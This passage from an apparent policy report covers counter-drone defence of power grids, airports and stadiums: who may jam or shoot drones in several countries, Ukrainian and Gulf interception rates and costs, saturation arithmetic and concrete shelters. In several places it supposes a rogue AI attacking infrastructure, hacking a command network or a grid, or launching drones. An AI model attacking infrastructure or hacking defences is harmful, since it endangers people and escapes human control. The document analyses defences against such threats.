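Britain relies mainly on the police. Deliberate jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and a guard who destroys someone else's drone risks prosecution for criminal damage. Police can jam a drone or take it over if a senior officer authorises interference with property or radio signals under the Police Act 1997. Since 2021 they have also been able to order a drone's pilot to land it, but this power doesn't help when a drone has no pilot.

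The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, an armed police force, guards nuclear power stations, so officers with police powers are already there when a drone arrives. Operators of most other power stations and substations have to call the local police. The Armed Forces Bill, which the government introduced in January 2026, contained new powers against drones near defence sites, but none for companies protecting their own plants.

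| | Who may jam | Who may shoot | Who gives the order | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | State services and approved operators | The same, with permitted equipment | Staff on site, under permits granted beforehand | Operators included since August 2026 |
| Poland | State forces and operators' designated units | The same | Unclear for operators' units | Restricted zones around energy sites |
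| Germany | Police | Police; soldiers, to prevent an especially serious accident | Police, or the defence ministry at a state's request | Wider military powers in 2026; new state police laws |
| United Kingdom | Police | Police, if the force is reasonable | A senior police officer, for jamming or takeover | Bill on drones near defence sites |

Other governments are at earlier stages. Austria's defence minister said in September that the state could not protect every site on its own. Austria intends to amend its telecommunications act, so the first step may be permission to jam drones, although Mladenova (2026) reported the plan under the headline *Unternehmen sollen Drohnen selber abschießen* ("Companies should shoot down drones themselves"). An Austrian working group is due to finish its report by the end of 2026. Luxembourg is still preparing a legal framework for its police and army, according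 to Marques (2026), in *Police et Armée pourront «détruire» des drones*.

### What utilities want

Some utilities have asked for authority to shoot drones down, but BDEW, a German association of more than 2,000 energy and water companies, would prefer the state to do it. In its *Stellungnahme Zum Regierungsentwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes (LuftSiG)* (2025), BDEW first asks the government to consider installing highly automated defences at the most critical sites that nothing else can protect.

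Where the state cannot do that, BDEW wants companies to be able to apply for *Beleihung*, a form of delegation in which a private body exercises a specific public power under official supervision. Germany already delegates some airport security work to private firms. BDEW attaches several conditions:

- A company would receive powers only if it asked for them, and would have no general duty to stop drones.
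- The state would pay for the equipment, perhaps from the defence budget.
- Authorised companies could use lasers, microwaves and non-explosive physical countermeasures, while the state would keep the methods most likely to harm bystanders.
- The state would carry the liability.

Under the liability rule, if an authorised guard brought a drone down on a passing car, the driver would claim against the state, not the company. The state might then try to recover the money from the company. German law lets the state recover money from civil servants only if they acted with intent or gross negligence, and BDEW wants the same protection for companies.

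These terms would suit the companies very well, since they would be allowed but not required to bring down drones and would pass on most of the cost. Keeping gross negligence as an exception would at least give them a reason to train their staff properly. BDEW is also right to ask for more than jammers, which do little against self-guided or fibre-optic drones.

### Ukraine's company air defence groups

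Ukraine went further in November 2025, when its government began an experimental scheme that lets approved operators of critical infrastructure form their own air defence groups to protect their sites during martial law. The defence ministry oversees the scheme, and the groups work within the air force's command system, so they are closer to an auxiliary force than to private guards making their own decisions.

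Ukrainian officials have reported that company groups have shot down some drones. The scheme is hard to judge from such reports without knowing how many drones flew past the groups, or whether nearby military units would have stopped the ones they shot down.

The command arrangement is probably the most useful part for other countries to copy. A group that shares the air force's data on what is flying can get a warning long before its own sensors detect anything, and is less likely to fire at friendly aircraft. But Ukraine's airspace has been closed to civilian flights since February 2022, and its companies face attacks of a kind that no EU country faces. The larger risk there is usually letting a drone through, whereas a mistake near Frankfurt could bring down an air ambulance.

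### What the European Union can do

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the European Commission cannot decide who may shoot down a drone over a Polish substation. It can propose technical rules for drones sold in the single market and fund equipment. The EU's SAFE programme offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, which can include counter-drone systems. The Commission also wants member states to connect their defences under the European Drone Defence Initiative, which began as a proposal for a "drone wall" on the eastern border. It wants the system fully working by the end of 2027.

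The Commission's February 2026 action plan found that site operators generally lack the authority to stop drones, partly because of rules on aviation safety and radio interference, according to EconoTimes. The plan proposes guidance for operators and a feasibility study on a common minimum legal framework, but leaves national governments to respond to incidents. A feasibility study is only an early step toward a law, so the differences between countries will probably last for years.

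Member states could get results sooner if they accepted each other's trials. Luxembourg, for example, could buy a system that France had already evaluated and spend its money on training instead. Common standards for tests and data would also let neighbouring countries exchange warnings while using different systems, so that they would not all have the same weakness.

### The case for private powers and the objections

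The main reason to give operators the power to bring down drones is that their guards are already at the site, while police or soldiers may be many minutes away. France's General Fabien Mandon told deputies that operators should have counter-drone equipment so that the armed forces do not have to cover every exposed site. But Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, the head of the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, thinks the authorities and the armed forces should remain responsible. Permanently stationed police, such as Britain's nuclear police, could react just as fast as company guards at the most important sites.

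That would not work for thousands of small sites, but private guards wouldn't be enough there either. The German energy company E.ON has about 2,720 substations in Germany. Keeping one guard on duty at each around the clock would take five people per substation, or about 13,600 in total. E.ON's chief executive has said that operators must assume that some attacks will succeed. Private guards with the power to bring down drones could therefore protect large plants and a few vital substations, but the rest would need automated defences or ways to limit the damage.

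Automation makes mistaken identity a more serious problem. BDEW suggests that every unauthorised drone inside a restricted zone would be unlawful, so an automatic system could legitimately act against it. Suppose 100 sites each see ten lawful drones a day. A system that wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 lawful drones would make about one mistake a day. If restricted zones cut lawful traffic to one flight a week at each site, it would make one about every 70 days. Even at that rate, a person should still confirm the target wherever there is time.

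Company guards might be too quick to fire, but official crews also make mistakes, as when a US crew fired a laser at what may have been a party balloon. Training and a reliable list of lawful flights probably matter more than who employs the guard. A hijacked drone could still be on the list, so an automatic system should also check that each drone keeps to its scheduled route.

Several armed organisations in the same airspace could interfere with each other. One company's jammer might cut the link to a police interceptor, or two crews might chase the same drone while another flew past. French permits reduce the risk by limiting the equipment and the area in advance, and Ukraine puts company groups under military command. If a central commander had to approve every shot, the response would be too slow, and an AI that broke into the command network could delay the whole defence. It would be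 better if the authorities could order a site to hold fire, but trained staff could act if they received no order.

France's approach seems the most promising for large plants, provided that the state also settles who is liable. It moves the slow decisions to before an attack and still gives officials a say over the equipment. For a small substation, approval, training and equipment could easily cost more than they are worth.

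### What the first cases could settle

A large French plant with a permit can now respond to a drone itself, while a similar German plant has to call the police. To compare the two rules, both governments could record how long it takes from the first detection until someone can act, and how many drones leave or reach the site before then. If German police took ten minutes and French guards took 30 seconds, the German rule would be hard to defend at the most important plants. If French guards usually waited for advice from the police, the new power would have changed little.

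French and Polish authorities should also publish every case in which an operator acted against a lawful aircraft, along with any injury or damage. A few years without such a case would not prove that private guards are safe, because operators would have to act about 300 times without hitting a lawful drone before anyone could be 95% confident that they get it wrong less than 1% of the time. Real incidents may be too rare for that, so governments would need to add exercises in which crews must tell intruders from lawful flights.

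The liability dispute may take fewer cases to settle. One Polish court judgment on a falling drone would show infrastructure operators what they risk, and insurance prices would show how serious insurers think that risk is. If insurers refused cover even after the state had accepted liability, that would be a good reason to leave the job of bringing down drones with the police.

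## Would military point defence work at civilian sites?

Ukraine's forces and those of the Gulf states, which Iran attacked with drones and missiles in 2026, have the most experience of shooting down drones. They have usually stopped between 75% and 95% of long-range attack drones. A civilian site that bought the same weapons would probably stop a smaller share, because much of that success depends on fighter aircraft, nationwide warning networks and rules that let crews shoot quickly.

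### Ukraine's interception rates

Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, according to Kossov (2026). Interceptor drones accounted for much of the increase. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that in February they made a third of Ukraine's aerial kills and brought down more than 70% of the Shahed attack drones destroyed over Kyiv.

Ukrainian companies produced 100,000 of these interceptors in 2025. One model, the Sting from Wild Hornets, flies at over 300 km/h. Another, the P1-Sun, brought down more than 3,000 Shaheds between the start of 2026 and late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

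Russia responded by fitting its Geran drones with jet engines. The first jet version flies at 300–350 km/h, about twice as fast as the propeller version, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones*. Ukraine's mobile fire groups used to have about a minute to react, but may have as little as six seconds against the faster drones, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026).

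In September, Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 jet drones Russia launched. By early December, its commander-in-chief put the rate at 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) and h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) give figures for October and late November.

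| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% |

The slower drones in the November figure include decoys, while those for October and December cover only Shaheds.

These figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to make them look good. They count drones that electronic warfare diverted as well as those that crews shot down. But the military also published its poor results in September and October, which makes the later improvement easier to believe.

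Even a high interception rate lets many drones through when the attacker sends thousands. In October, 1,614 of 6,473 Shaheds got past the defences, an average of 52 a day. According to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), about 255 jet drones and 70 others got through in the last full week of November. Some of these probably crashed or missed their targets.

Much of the recovery against jet drones depended on aircraft that no civilian site could have. F-16 fighters made 40% of the successful interceptions, according to Fenbert. If Ukraine stops 80% of jet drones, its other weapons stop about 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Without F-16s, the rate would be somewhat higher than 48%, since other weapons would have caught some of the drones that the fighters shot down.

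Ukraine took several months to adapt to a faster drone, even with a large industry working on the problem and fresh evidence every night. A civilian site would have no such practice, so it might first encounter an unfamiliar drone when an AI attacker uses one against it.

### The Gulf states in the war with Iran

After US and Israeli strikes killed its leader at the end of February 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf states, which had some of the best air defences available. In the first days of the war, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 812 drones and intercepted 755 (93%), according to defence ministry figures in Aletihad (2026). A later count in Aletihad was 1,385 out of 1,475 (94%). By 31 March the UAE had engaged 1,977 drones, according to Janes (2026).

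CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the UAE's and Kuwait's figures, but finds them consistent with Ukraine's results when it has enough air defence systems. The figures may therefore be roughly right.

The drones and missiles that got through did serious damage. According to Lawfare, Iran fired more than 4,300 drones and missiles at the Gulf states and hit international airports, Kuwait's power grid and Bahrain's refinery. The UAE had stopped more than nine in ten drones. Even so, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

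Kuwait's airport had the same problem on a smaller scale. *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026) reports that Iran aimed 30 drones and missiles at Kuwait in early June, and at least one drone hit a passenger terminal. If Kuwait had a 97% chance of stopping each of the 30, independently, the chance of at least one getting through would still be about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Kuwait had Patriot missile batteries and hosted six US bases, but it is close to Iran and had very little warning.

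Partial protection can defeat an attacker's strategy, as Buterin points out. For example, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, argues that Iran failed to make its neighbours put pressure on the United States, largely because the neighbours' defences worked. But partial protection would not reassure people in a stadium, where a single drone getting through might achieve the attacker's aim.

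### The cost of each interception

Weapons that can stop the same drone differ in price by a factor of about a thousand.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000–5,000 |
| US Coyote interceptor | $100,000 |
| Missile for the NASAMS air defence system | Just over $1 million |
| Patriot missile | $3–4 million |
| Shahed drone, for comparison | $20,000–50,000 |

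Most of these prices come from C4ISRNET. The Coyote's price comes from RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*. Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* gives the upper Patriot figure and the price range for the Shahed.

Destroying a drone costs more than the price of one interceptor, on average, because some interceptors fail. Ukraine's President Zelensky has put the success rate of interceptor drones at over 60%, which would mean using fewer than two for each drone destroyed, at a cost of up to about $8,000. But in February, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, each success would cost between $13,000 and $21,000. The real cost is probably lower, since some interceptors must have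 returned without finding a target. Zelensky estimates it at about $10,000 per Shahed, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*.

Jet drones cost more to stop. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

The Gulf states paid far more than Ukraine does for a typical interception. *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* estimates that the UAE spent between $500,000 and $1.5 million on each drone it destroyed. According to CSIS, the Gulf states used Patriots against ballistic and cruise missiles, so Patriots were not the main reason for the high cost. Middle East Eye reported that Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, called the UAE's success rate "extraordinary" but warned that the financial toll was enormous.

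Supply became a problem as well as cost. The UAE and Kuwait may have used about 75% of their Patriot missiles and Bahrain up to 87%, according to estimates by the think tank JINSA, reported by Fox News. The United States has agreed to sell more, but some could take years to arrive, according to AGSI. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help with cheap interceptors early in the war. In April, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar signed a ten-year drone agreement with Ukraine, according to ORF Middle East.

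The cost of stopping a drone, relative to the drone's own price, matters less to an airport than to an army. An army may have to stop drones every night for years, and it cannot keep this up if each interception costs ten times as much as the drone. An airport might face one attack in decades, and a $1 million missile would be worth its price if it saved an airliner. The airport's difficulty is paying for a crew through years without an attack, and having enough shots ready for an attack that lasts a minute.

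### How saturation works

A simple formula gives the average number of drones that get through:

expected number getting through = N − p × min(N, cT/s)

N is the number of drones that arrive, and p is the chance that one engagement stops its target. The defence can engage c drones at once, each engagement takes s seconds, and the engagement window lasts T seconds. The defence can therefore engage up to cT/s drones, and "min" means the smaller of that number and N. The formula assumes that all the drones arrive together and that the defenders can engage each one only once.

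Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to engage incoming drones, handles one at a time, takes 10 seconds over each and stops 90% of those it engages. It can engage six. If six arrive, an average of 0.6 get through (6 − 0.9 × 6). If 20 arrive, the crew still engages only six, so an average of 14.6 get through (20 − 0.9 × 6). Sending just over three times as many drones gets about 24 times as many past the defence.

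| Defence | Drones it can engage | Get through if 6 arrive | Get through if 20 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crew, 60 seconds | 6 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| One crew, 20 seconds | 2 | 4.2 | 18.2 |
| Two crews, 60 seconds | 12 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| Weapon that hits five at once, 60 seconds | 30 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A weapon that hits several drones at once, such as a high-power microwave, makes the largest difference. It also leaves time for a second shot at the survivors, which is not included in the table. But it can reach that capacity only if the drones are close enough together for one beam to cover five.

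The averages don't show how likely it is that at least one drone gets through. If six drones arrive and a crew engages them all, with a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). If 20 arrive and all are engaged, it is 88%. The average is the more useful figure for a power station with spare equipment, which may survive one hit, but for a crowd the chance of any hit matters more.

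If Ukraine's fire groups need ten seconds to engage a drone and have only six, they can't complete even one engagement. Faster drones can therefore defeat a defence without any increase in numbers. Decoys add to the numbers instead, using up engagements while flying at normal speed. Cheap foam and plywood decoys make up about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks, according to C4ISRNET.

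Layers of defence protect a site less well when they share a sensor. If a site has two independent layers that each stop 90% of the drones that reach them, an average of 0.2 out of 20 drones get through (20 × 0.1 × 0.1). If both layers depend on the same radar, and it misses one drone in 20, the average rises sixfold to about 1.2, because neither layer can engage a drone that the radar has missed. If an intruder switches the radar off, all 20 get through, no matter how many weapons the site has.

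Ukraine has had versions of this problem. Meduza reports that its interceptors depended on a network of radars, cameras and microphones, and that the microphones found older Geran drones by the sound of their piston engines. Jet engines on newer Gerans changed the sound and made the drones harder to catch. In February 2026, a move to cut off Russian users of the Starlink satellite network also disconnected Ukrainian units, and parts of the front could not intercept drones. C4ISRNET quotes the commander of one interceptor unit as saying his crews need better radar.

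A site with two types of countermeasure should have at least two ways to detect drones, each running on a separate computer. This would protect the site better than adding a third weapon that relied on the same radar.

### National networks and single sites

The wartime figures describe the defence of whole countries rather than point defence of a single site. An older Geran flying at 165 km/h takes nearly two hours to cover 300 kilometres, so several crews may get a chance to stop it before it nears its target. C4ISRNET reports that Ukrainian crews have begun to pass a target from one sector to the next. If three crews each had a 55% chance of stopping a drone, together they would stop about 91% of drones, but the last crew, alone at the power station, would still stop only 55% of those that reached it.

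Small drones could start much closer. A quadcopter launched 2 kilometres from a stadium and flying at 20 m/s arrives in 100 seconds, so a national warning network might not help. Ukraine's forces stopped more than 43,000 short-range drones in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), but without the number that got through, we can't calculate a success rate. The best wartime statistics are therefore about large, long-range drones, while a rogue AI without state backing would more easily obtain small ones.

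There is less evidence on the defence of single sites, and it is mixed. In a 2023 attack in Syria, Coyote interceptors brought down several drones, but one got through and injured several Kurdish fighters, according to RUSI. The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026) reported that drones damaged US air bases during the war with Iran, and that a RUSI analyst concluded such bases urgently needed more short-range defences and physical protection. Civilian operators are unlikely to find it easy to protect their sites if the US military had not adequately protected its own bases in a war zone.

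### Falling debris

Debris from an intercepted drone still falls to the ground. In the first days of the war, falling debris and other effects of the UAE's interceptions killed three people and caused 68 minor injuries, according to its defence ministry. The UAE had by then intercepted 755 drones and 172 ballistic missiles, so about one person died for every 300 interceptions. Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station, reported that debris also damaged civilian buildings.

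In a war, the decision to bring down an attack drone is usually easy, because an intact Shahed would do more harm than its debris. It is harder at a stadium. A small quadcopter makes much less debris than a Shahed or a ballistic missile, but there may be somebody in nearly every square metre below it, and most of the drones that defenders see are harmless. If only one in 1,000 drones that a crew brought down were dangerous, even a small risk from each falling drone could outweigh the benefit.

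A power station or refinery has more room, so its operators could mark out areas where debris would do little harm and place interceptors to meet drones there. They would have to engage the drones further out, which requires earlier detection and leaves less time to intercept them.

### Crowded airspace and the El Paso closure

Ukraine's crews seldom have to worry about hitting an airliner because there are no civilian flights overhead. Point defence is harder where civilian aircraft still fly, as the United States found in February 2026 when border officers fired a military laser near El Paso without consulting the FAA.

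The FAA announced a ten-day ban on flights below about 18,000 feet within ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) of El Paso's airport, according to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026). It lifted the ban after 7 hours and 24 minutes, and airlines cancelled 19% of that day's flights.

The cause of the closure is less certain. The Trump administration said that Mexican drug cartels' drones had entered US airspace. But officials told DW and other outlets that the FAA feared the laser could endanger aircraft, and that the Army had gone ahead before a meeting on the subject planned for 20 February. An official told NPR that the Pentagon had allowed the border agency to use the laser against a suspected cartel drone (Michigan Public, 2026). A source told ABC News that the target was a balloon (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute*, 2026). In all the anonymous accounts,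 the agencies had not coordinated, and later events support this. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reported in March that the two agencies would test the weapon together, after a second laser incident and another closure in Texas.

If using a laser at an airport means grounding every aircraft, an attacker who wants only to disrupt flights succeeds as soon as the crew prepares to fire. Interceptor drones could cause the same problem, though probably over a smaller area.

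The government has since tried to prevent a repeat. Under the agreement that five federal departments signed on 9 November 2026, the FAA will review proposed counter-drone systems for safety and recommend precautions, and it can restrict the airspace if those are not enough, according to IANS's *USA expand counter-drone cooperation* (2026). The FAA has already completed a safety assessment of the military's high-energy laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). The Secretary of War said that the use of lasers on the southern border had shown they can work safely alongside civilian aviation.

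The agreement is progress on safety, but it does not show how many drones a laser would stop. The southern border also has a temporary flight restriction and far less air traffic than a large city. The agreement should still help civilian sites if the FAA processes the applications quickly.

At least one site away from the border already has a laser. Security sources confirmed in November that the military had deployed LOCUST, a laser from the US company AeroVironment, at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida estate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration launches US counter-drone safety strategy*. US military commands confirmed that they had placed counter-drone and air defence equipment there at the Secret Service's request, but gave no operational details. The deployment shows that the government will accept a laser near civilian homes to protect an exceptional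 site, but it is weak evidence that lasers would work at ordinary sites, which do not have military crews or the Secret Service.

### Peacetime routine

Wartime crews also get constant practice and know that an unknown drone is probably hostile. Peacetime military bases are a closer comparison for a power station, and their record is not encouraging. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports that drones intrude at US military installations once or twice a day. Officers described recording sightings by hand in a spreadsheet and turning them into a slide for their commander every day. The head of Base Operations told Vincent that many counter-drone systems see only a small area and do not share their data with other sites. Her company sells software to replace this manual process, so she has a commercial interest,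 but the officers' complaints are specific enough to take seriously.

Boredom might be as serious a problem as poor software, because a crew at a power station could watch harmless drones for ten years before an attack. Regular exercises would help but would add to the cost.

### What the November 2026 trials tested

Cheap interceptors and nets are the countermeasures most likely to suit civilian sites, and the US government has begun to test them for that purpose. From 3 to 13 November 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) evaluated systems from 11 companies at a test site run by the Choctaw Nation in Oklahoma. The trial, Kinetic IV, covered interceptors, nets and directed-energy weapons that disable a drone's electronics, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech at Choctaw Nation Testbed in Oklahoma* (2026). Brest (2026) reports in *DHS tests counter-drone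 weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options* that the trial focused mainly on physical interception.

Testers measured effectiveness, reliability, setup time, ease of deployment and collateral effects. Armies at war care less about collateral effects than stadium operators do, so Ukraine's results cannot provide information about them. Some of the systems are meant to deal with several drones at once, which would address saturation.

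In a smaller trial in September, local police who would use the equipment spent a week testing counter-drone systems against several drones at a federal test site, under NUSTL's supervision. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026), the laboratory's reports for buyers include test results and guidance on how to use them. If those reports gave the time per engagement as well as the success rate, a police force could use both in the saturation formula to estimate how many drones its crew could handle.

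Neither trial puts an interceptor on the approved list for US police or lets site operators use one.

### A rough cost for 100 power stations

Suppose a country wants to protect 100 large power stations day and night with radars, cameras and interceptor drones. Each site has three people on duty, one watching the sensors and two piloting interceptors. As before, keeping one post filled around the clock takes five employees, so each site needs 15. The interceptor price is the upper end of the Ukrainian range. The other prices are assumptions, and real bids could easily be half or double those amounts.

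| Item | Assumption | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| Radars and cameras | Two separate sets | $4 million once |
| Launchers and control stations | Two | $2 million once |
| Interceptor drones | 50 at $5,000 | $250,000 once |
| Replacing equipment | Every ten years | $625,000 a year |
| Upkeep and exercises | 10% of the purchase price | $625,000 a year |
| Staff | 15 at $150,000 each, including overheads | $2.25 million a year |
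| **Total, with the purchase spread over ten years** | | **$3.5 million a year** |

Equipment for 100 sites would cost $625 million to buy, more than the $500 million Congress provided in 2025 to help states and cities with counter-drone equipment. The full cost would be about $350 million a year, which a rich country could afford, especially if the alternative is a long blackout.

Staff account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Halving the price of all the equipment would save $62.5 million a year, while halving the number of staff would save $112.5 million. If each interceptor cost $100,000, like the Coyote, the annual total would rise only to about $445 million. Better automation would therefore save more than cheaper interceptors. But Ukraine's pilots still fly mostly by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work, as one unit commander says in C4ISRNET's report.

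This money would buy only a modest defence. With two pilots, the site could engage two drones at once, like the two crews in the saturation table, so about nine out of 20 drones would still get through. Even that estimate is optimistic, because an interceptor flying at 300 km/h needs about 10 seconds to cover 800 metres, before allowing for take-off or a missed first pass.

The same protection would be far too expensive for small sites. At $3.5 million per site per year, defending E.ON's 2,720 German substations would cost about $9.5 billion a year. A country could spend less by moving crews between sites as threats changed, but a surprise attack might hit a site without a crew. Permanent military-style defence therefore makes sense, at most, for a few large sites that have open land around them and would be very hard to replace. Stadiums could share crews, since they need protection for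 only a few hours at a time.

### Measuring what survives the move

DHS could measure how much worse point defence performs at a civilian site by testing the same crew and equipment against the same harmless drones in two places. The crew would first defend a mock control building on an empty test range, where it could fire freely. It would then defend a working power station under peacetime rules, with lawful drones nearby, areas where debris must not fall, and no warning of when the test would begin.

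Small changes in a crew's speed and accuracy could let many more drones through. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to stop six drones and can engage only one at a time. On the range, it takes 10 seconds per drone and stops 90% of those it engages, so an average of 0.6 get through. At the power station, it has more to check, so it takes 20 seconds per drone, and it stops only 70%. It would have time to engage only three drones, and an average of 3.9 would get through (6 − 0.7 × 3). The slower pace alone would halve the average number stopped, from 5.4 to 2.7.

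Testers would need about 60 engagements in each place to have a good chance of detecting a fall in performance from 90% to 70%. They should add the peacetime conditions one at a time, because the remedies differ. If the checks on lawful aircraft caused most of the delay, a shared map of approved flights might restore much of the performance cheaply. If the limits on debris caused most of it, the site would need sensors and interceptors further out, or land it may not own.

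## Can infrastructure withstand the drones that get through?

Ukraine's air defence crews get practice every night and still miss some drones, so the operator of a civilian site should plan for some hits in any large attack. The harm depends on what the drones strike and how quickly people can repair the damage. For a power grid, concrete and spare parts could protect the public better than more interceptors would, but they would do very little to protect a crowd.

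Passive protection, such as a concrete wall, avoids most of the problems that make drones hard to stop in the air. A wall needs no radar, trained officer or legal permission. It works against self-guided drones as well as radio-controlled ones, and it has no software for an AI to hack.

It can also make up for weak interception:

share of drones that do serious damage = (1 − share stopped) × (1 − share of hits the protection withstands)

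Suppose a site stops half the drones and its walls withstand 60% of the hits. Then 20% of the drones do serious damage (0.5 × 0.4). Without the walls, the site would have to stop 80% of the drones to do as well.

### What a hit does at four kinds of site

A drone that hits a stadium kills or injures people, which repairs cannot undo. Damage to an airport's runway or terminal stops flights, which is expensive but usually lasts only hours or days. However, a full terminal is as vulnerable as a stadium.

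At a nuclear plant, people mainly fear a release of radiation. Thick concrete protects the reactor, but a plant also needs electricity from outside to run its cooling systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Update 331*, calls the substations that supply this electricity indispensable. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya plant lost all outside power for more than two hours on 13 December 2025, the twelfth such loss of the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. Backup generators supply power during these outages, but only while they work and have fuel.

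If a major substation fails, intact power stations may be unable to supply their customers, and water pumps, hospitals and phone networks may fail next. An arson attack on power cables in Berlin left 100,000 people without electricity for days in January 2026, according to *Sabotage Threats Have Put Europe’s Power Networks on Alert* (Paulsson, Martewicz and Ainger, 2026). But grid operators can often send power by another route, so one hit may cause no blackout, depending largely on whether the damaged equipment had a backup.

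### Concrete shelters in Ukraine

Ukraine's passive protection has faced more severe tests than any other country's. Russia attacked Ukraine's energy infrastructure 4,500 times in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to Ukrainian government figures in *Energy System Resilience*, a report by the International Energy Agency.

Engineers in Ukraine distinguish three levels of protection and use the more expensive ones mainly for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity and are hard to replace. The costs below come mainly from *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), which draws on the findings of a parliamentary commission. The dollar figures assume about 43 hryvnias to the dollar.

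| Level | What it consists of | What it should stop | Cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags, nets and wire cages full of rocks | Debris and near misses | Low | 90 facilities in 21 regions |
| 2 | A reinforced-concrete shelter around each transformer, often with jammers nearby | Direct hits by drones, and missile fragments | About $2.8 million per transformer for the grid operator, $5–12 million for a state agency | 69 transformers sheltered and connected by October 2025, 50 more under way |
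| 3 | A much larger permanent structure | Direct hits by single missiles | About $100 million per site | None finished; work halted |

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) gives the count of level 1 sites and reports that air raid alerts slow building near the front. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, began building its concrete shelters in the second half of 2023 and had about half of them in use two years later. The commission found that the state agency paid three to four times the market price, so a well-run programme elsewhere could cost less.

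The shelters seem to work well against drones. The commission recorded only one case of a missile breaking through a finished level 2 shelter and destroying the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost at sites where the shelters were unfinished. Ukraine's energy minister told parliament that some shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits (Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*).

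These reports come from the institutions responsible for the shelters, and nobody has published the total number of hits, so we can't calculate a survival rate. The IEA gives a more modest estimate from testing, in which levels 1 and 2 each reduce damage from indirect hits by about 50%.

The minister also argued that a shelter costs less than one $3 million Patriot missile, which is true at Ukrenergo's average price but not at the state agency's. For a civilian operator, permanent crews are a more useful comparison. At Ukrenergo's price, building one shelter at each of E.ON's 2,720 German substations would cost about $7.6 billion, while the crews described earlier would cost about $9.5 billion every year. German builders would probably charge more, and many substations have several transformers, but even at three times the price, the shelters would cost less than three years of crews. An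 operator could also start with the few substations whose loss would cut off the most people.

Burying equipment protects it better but takes much longer. Ukrenergo has put one substation in an underground bunker and started on a second, at tens of millions of dollars each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Burying all of its nearly 100 key substations at $30 million each would cost about $3 billion.

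Shelters have not prevented long power cuts across Ukraine. Households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, and in mid-January 2026 the country needed 18 gigawatts but could supply only about 11. One reason is that power stations are too big to enclose. The head of the state agency estimated that covering one large thermal plant would take about five years, and he called the idea unrealistic.

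Ukraine has therefore built many small sources of power. According to the IEA, the war has damaged or destroyed more than half of the capacity of its large power stations but only 7% of its small, scattered generation. Part of this gap must reflect Russia's choice of targets, since Russia has more reason to attack a large plant than a rooftop solar panel. But the IEA warns that small sources create thousands of possible entry points for hackers, so although they make the grid harder to bomb, they could make it easier for an AI to hack.

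### The strike on the Chornobyl shelter

On 14 February 2025, a Russian drone carrying high explosives hit the New Safe Confinement, a steel arch over the Chornobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. The arch keeps radioactive material in and lets engineers dismantle the unstable older shelter beneath it.

IAEA staff inspected the arch the next day. They found a hole about six metres across through both layers of cladding but measured normal radiation levels (IAEA, *Update 276*, 2025). Firefighters had to cut more than 340 holes to put out fires smouldering in the cladding, according to World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl shelter repairs*. The arch's designers had planned for tornadoes and earthquakes but not for drones.

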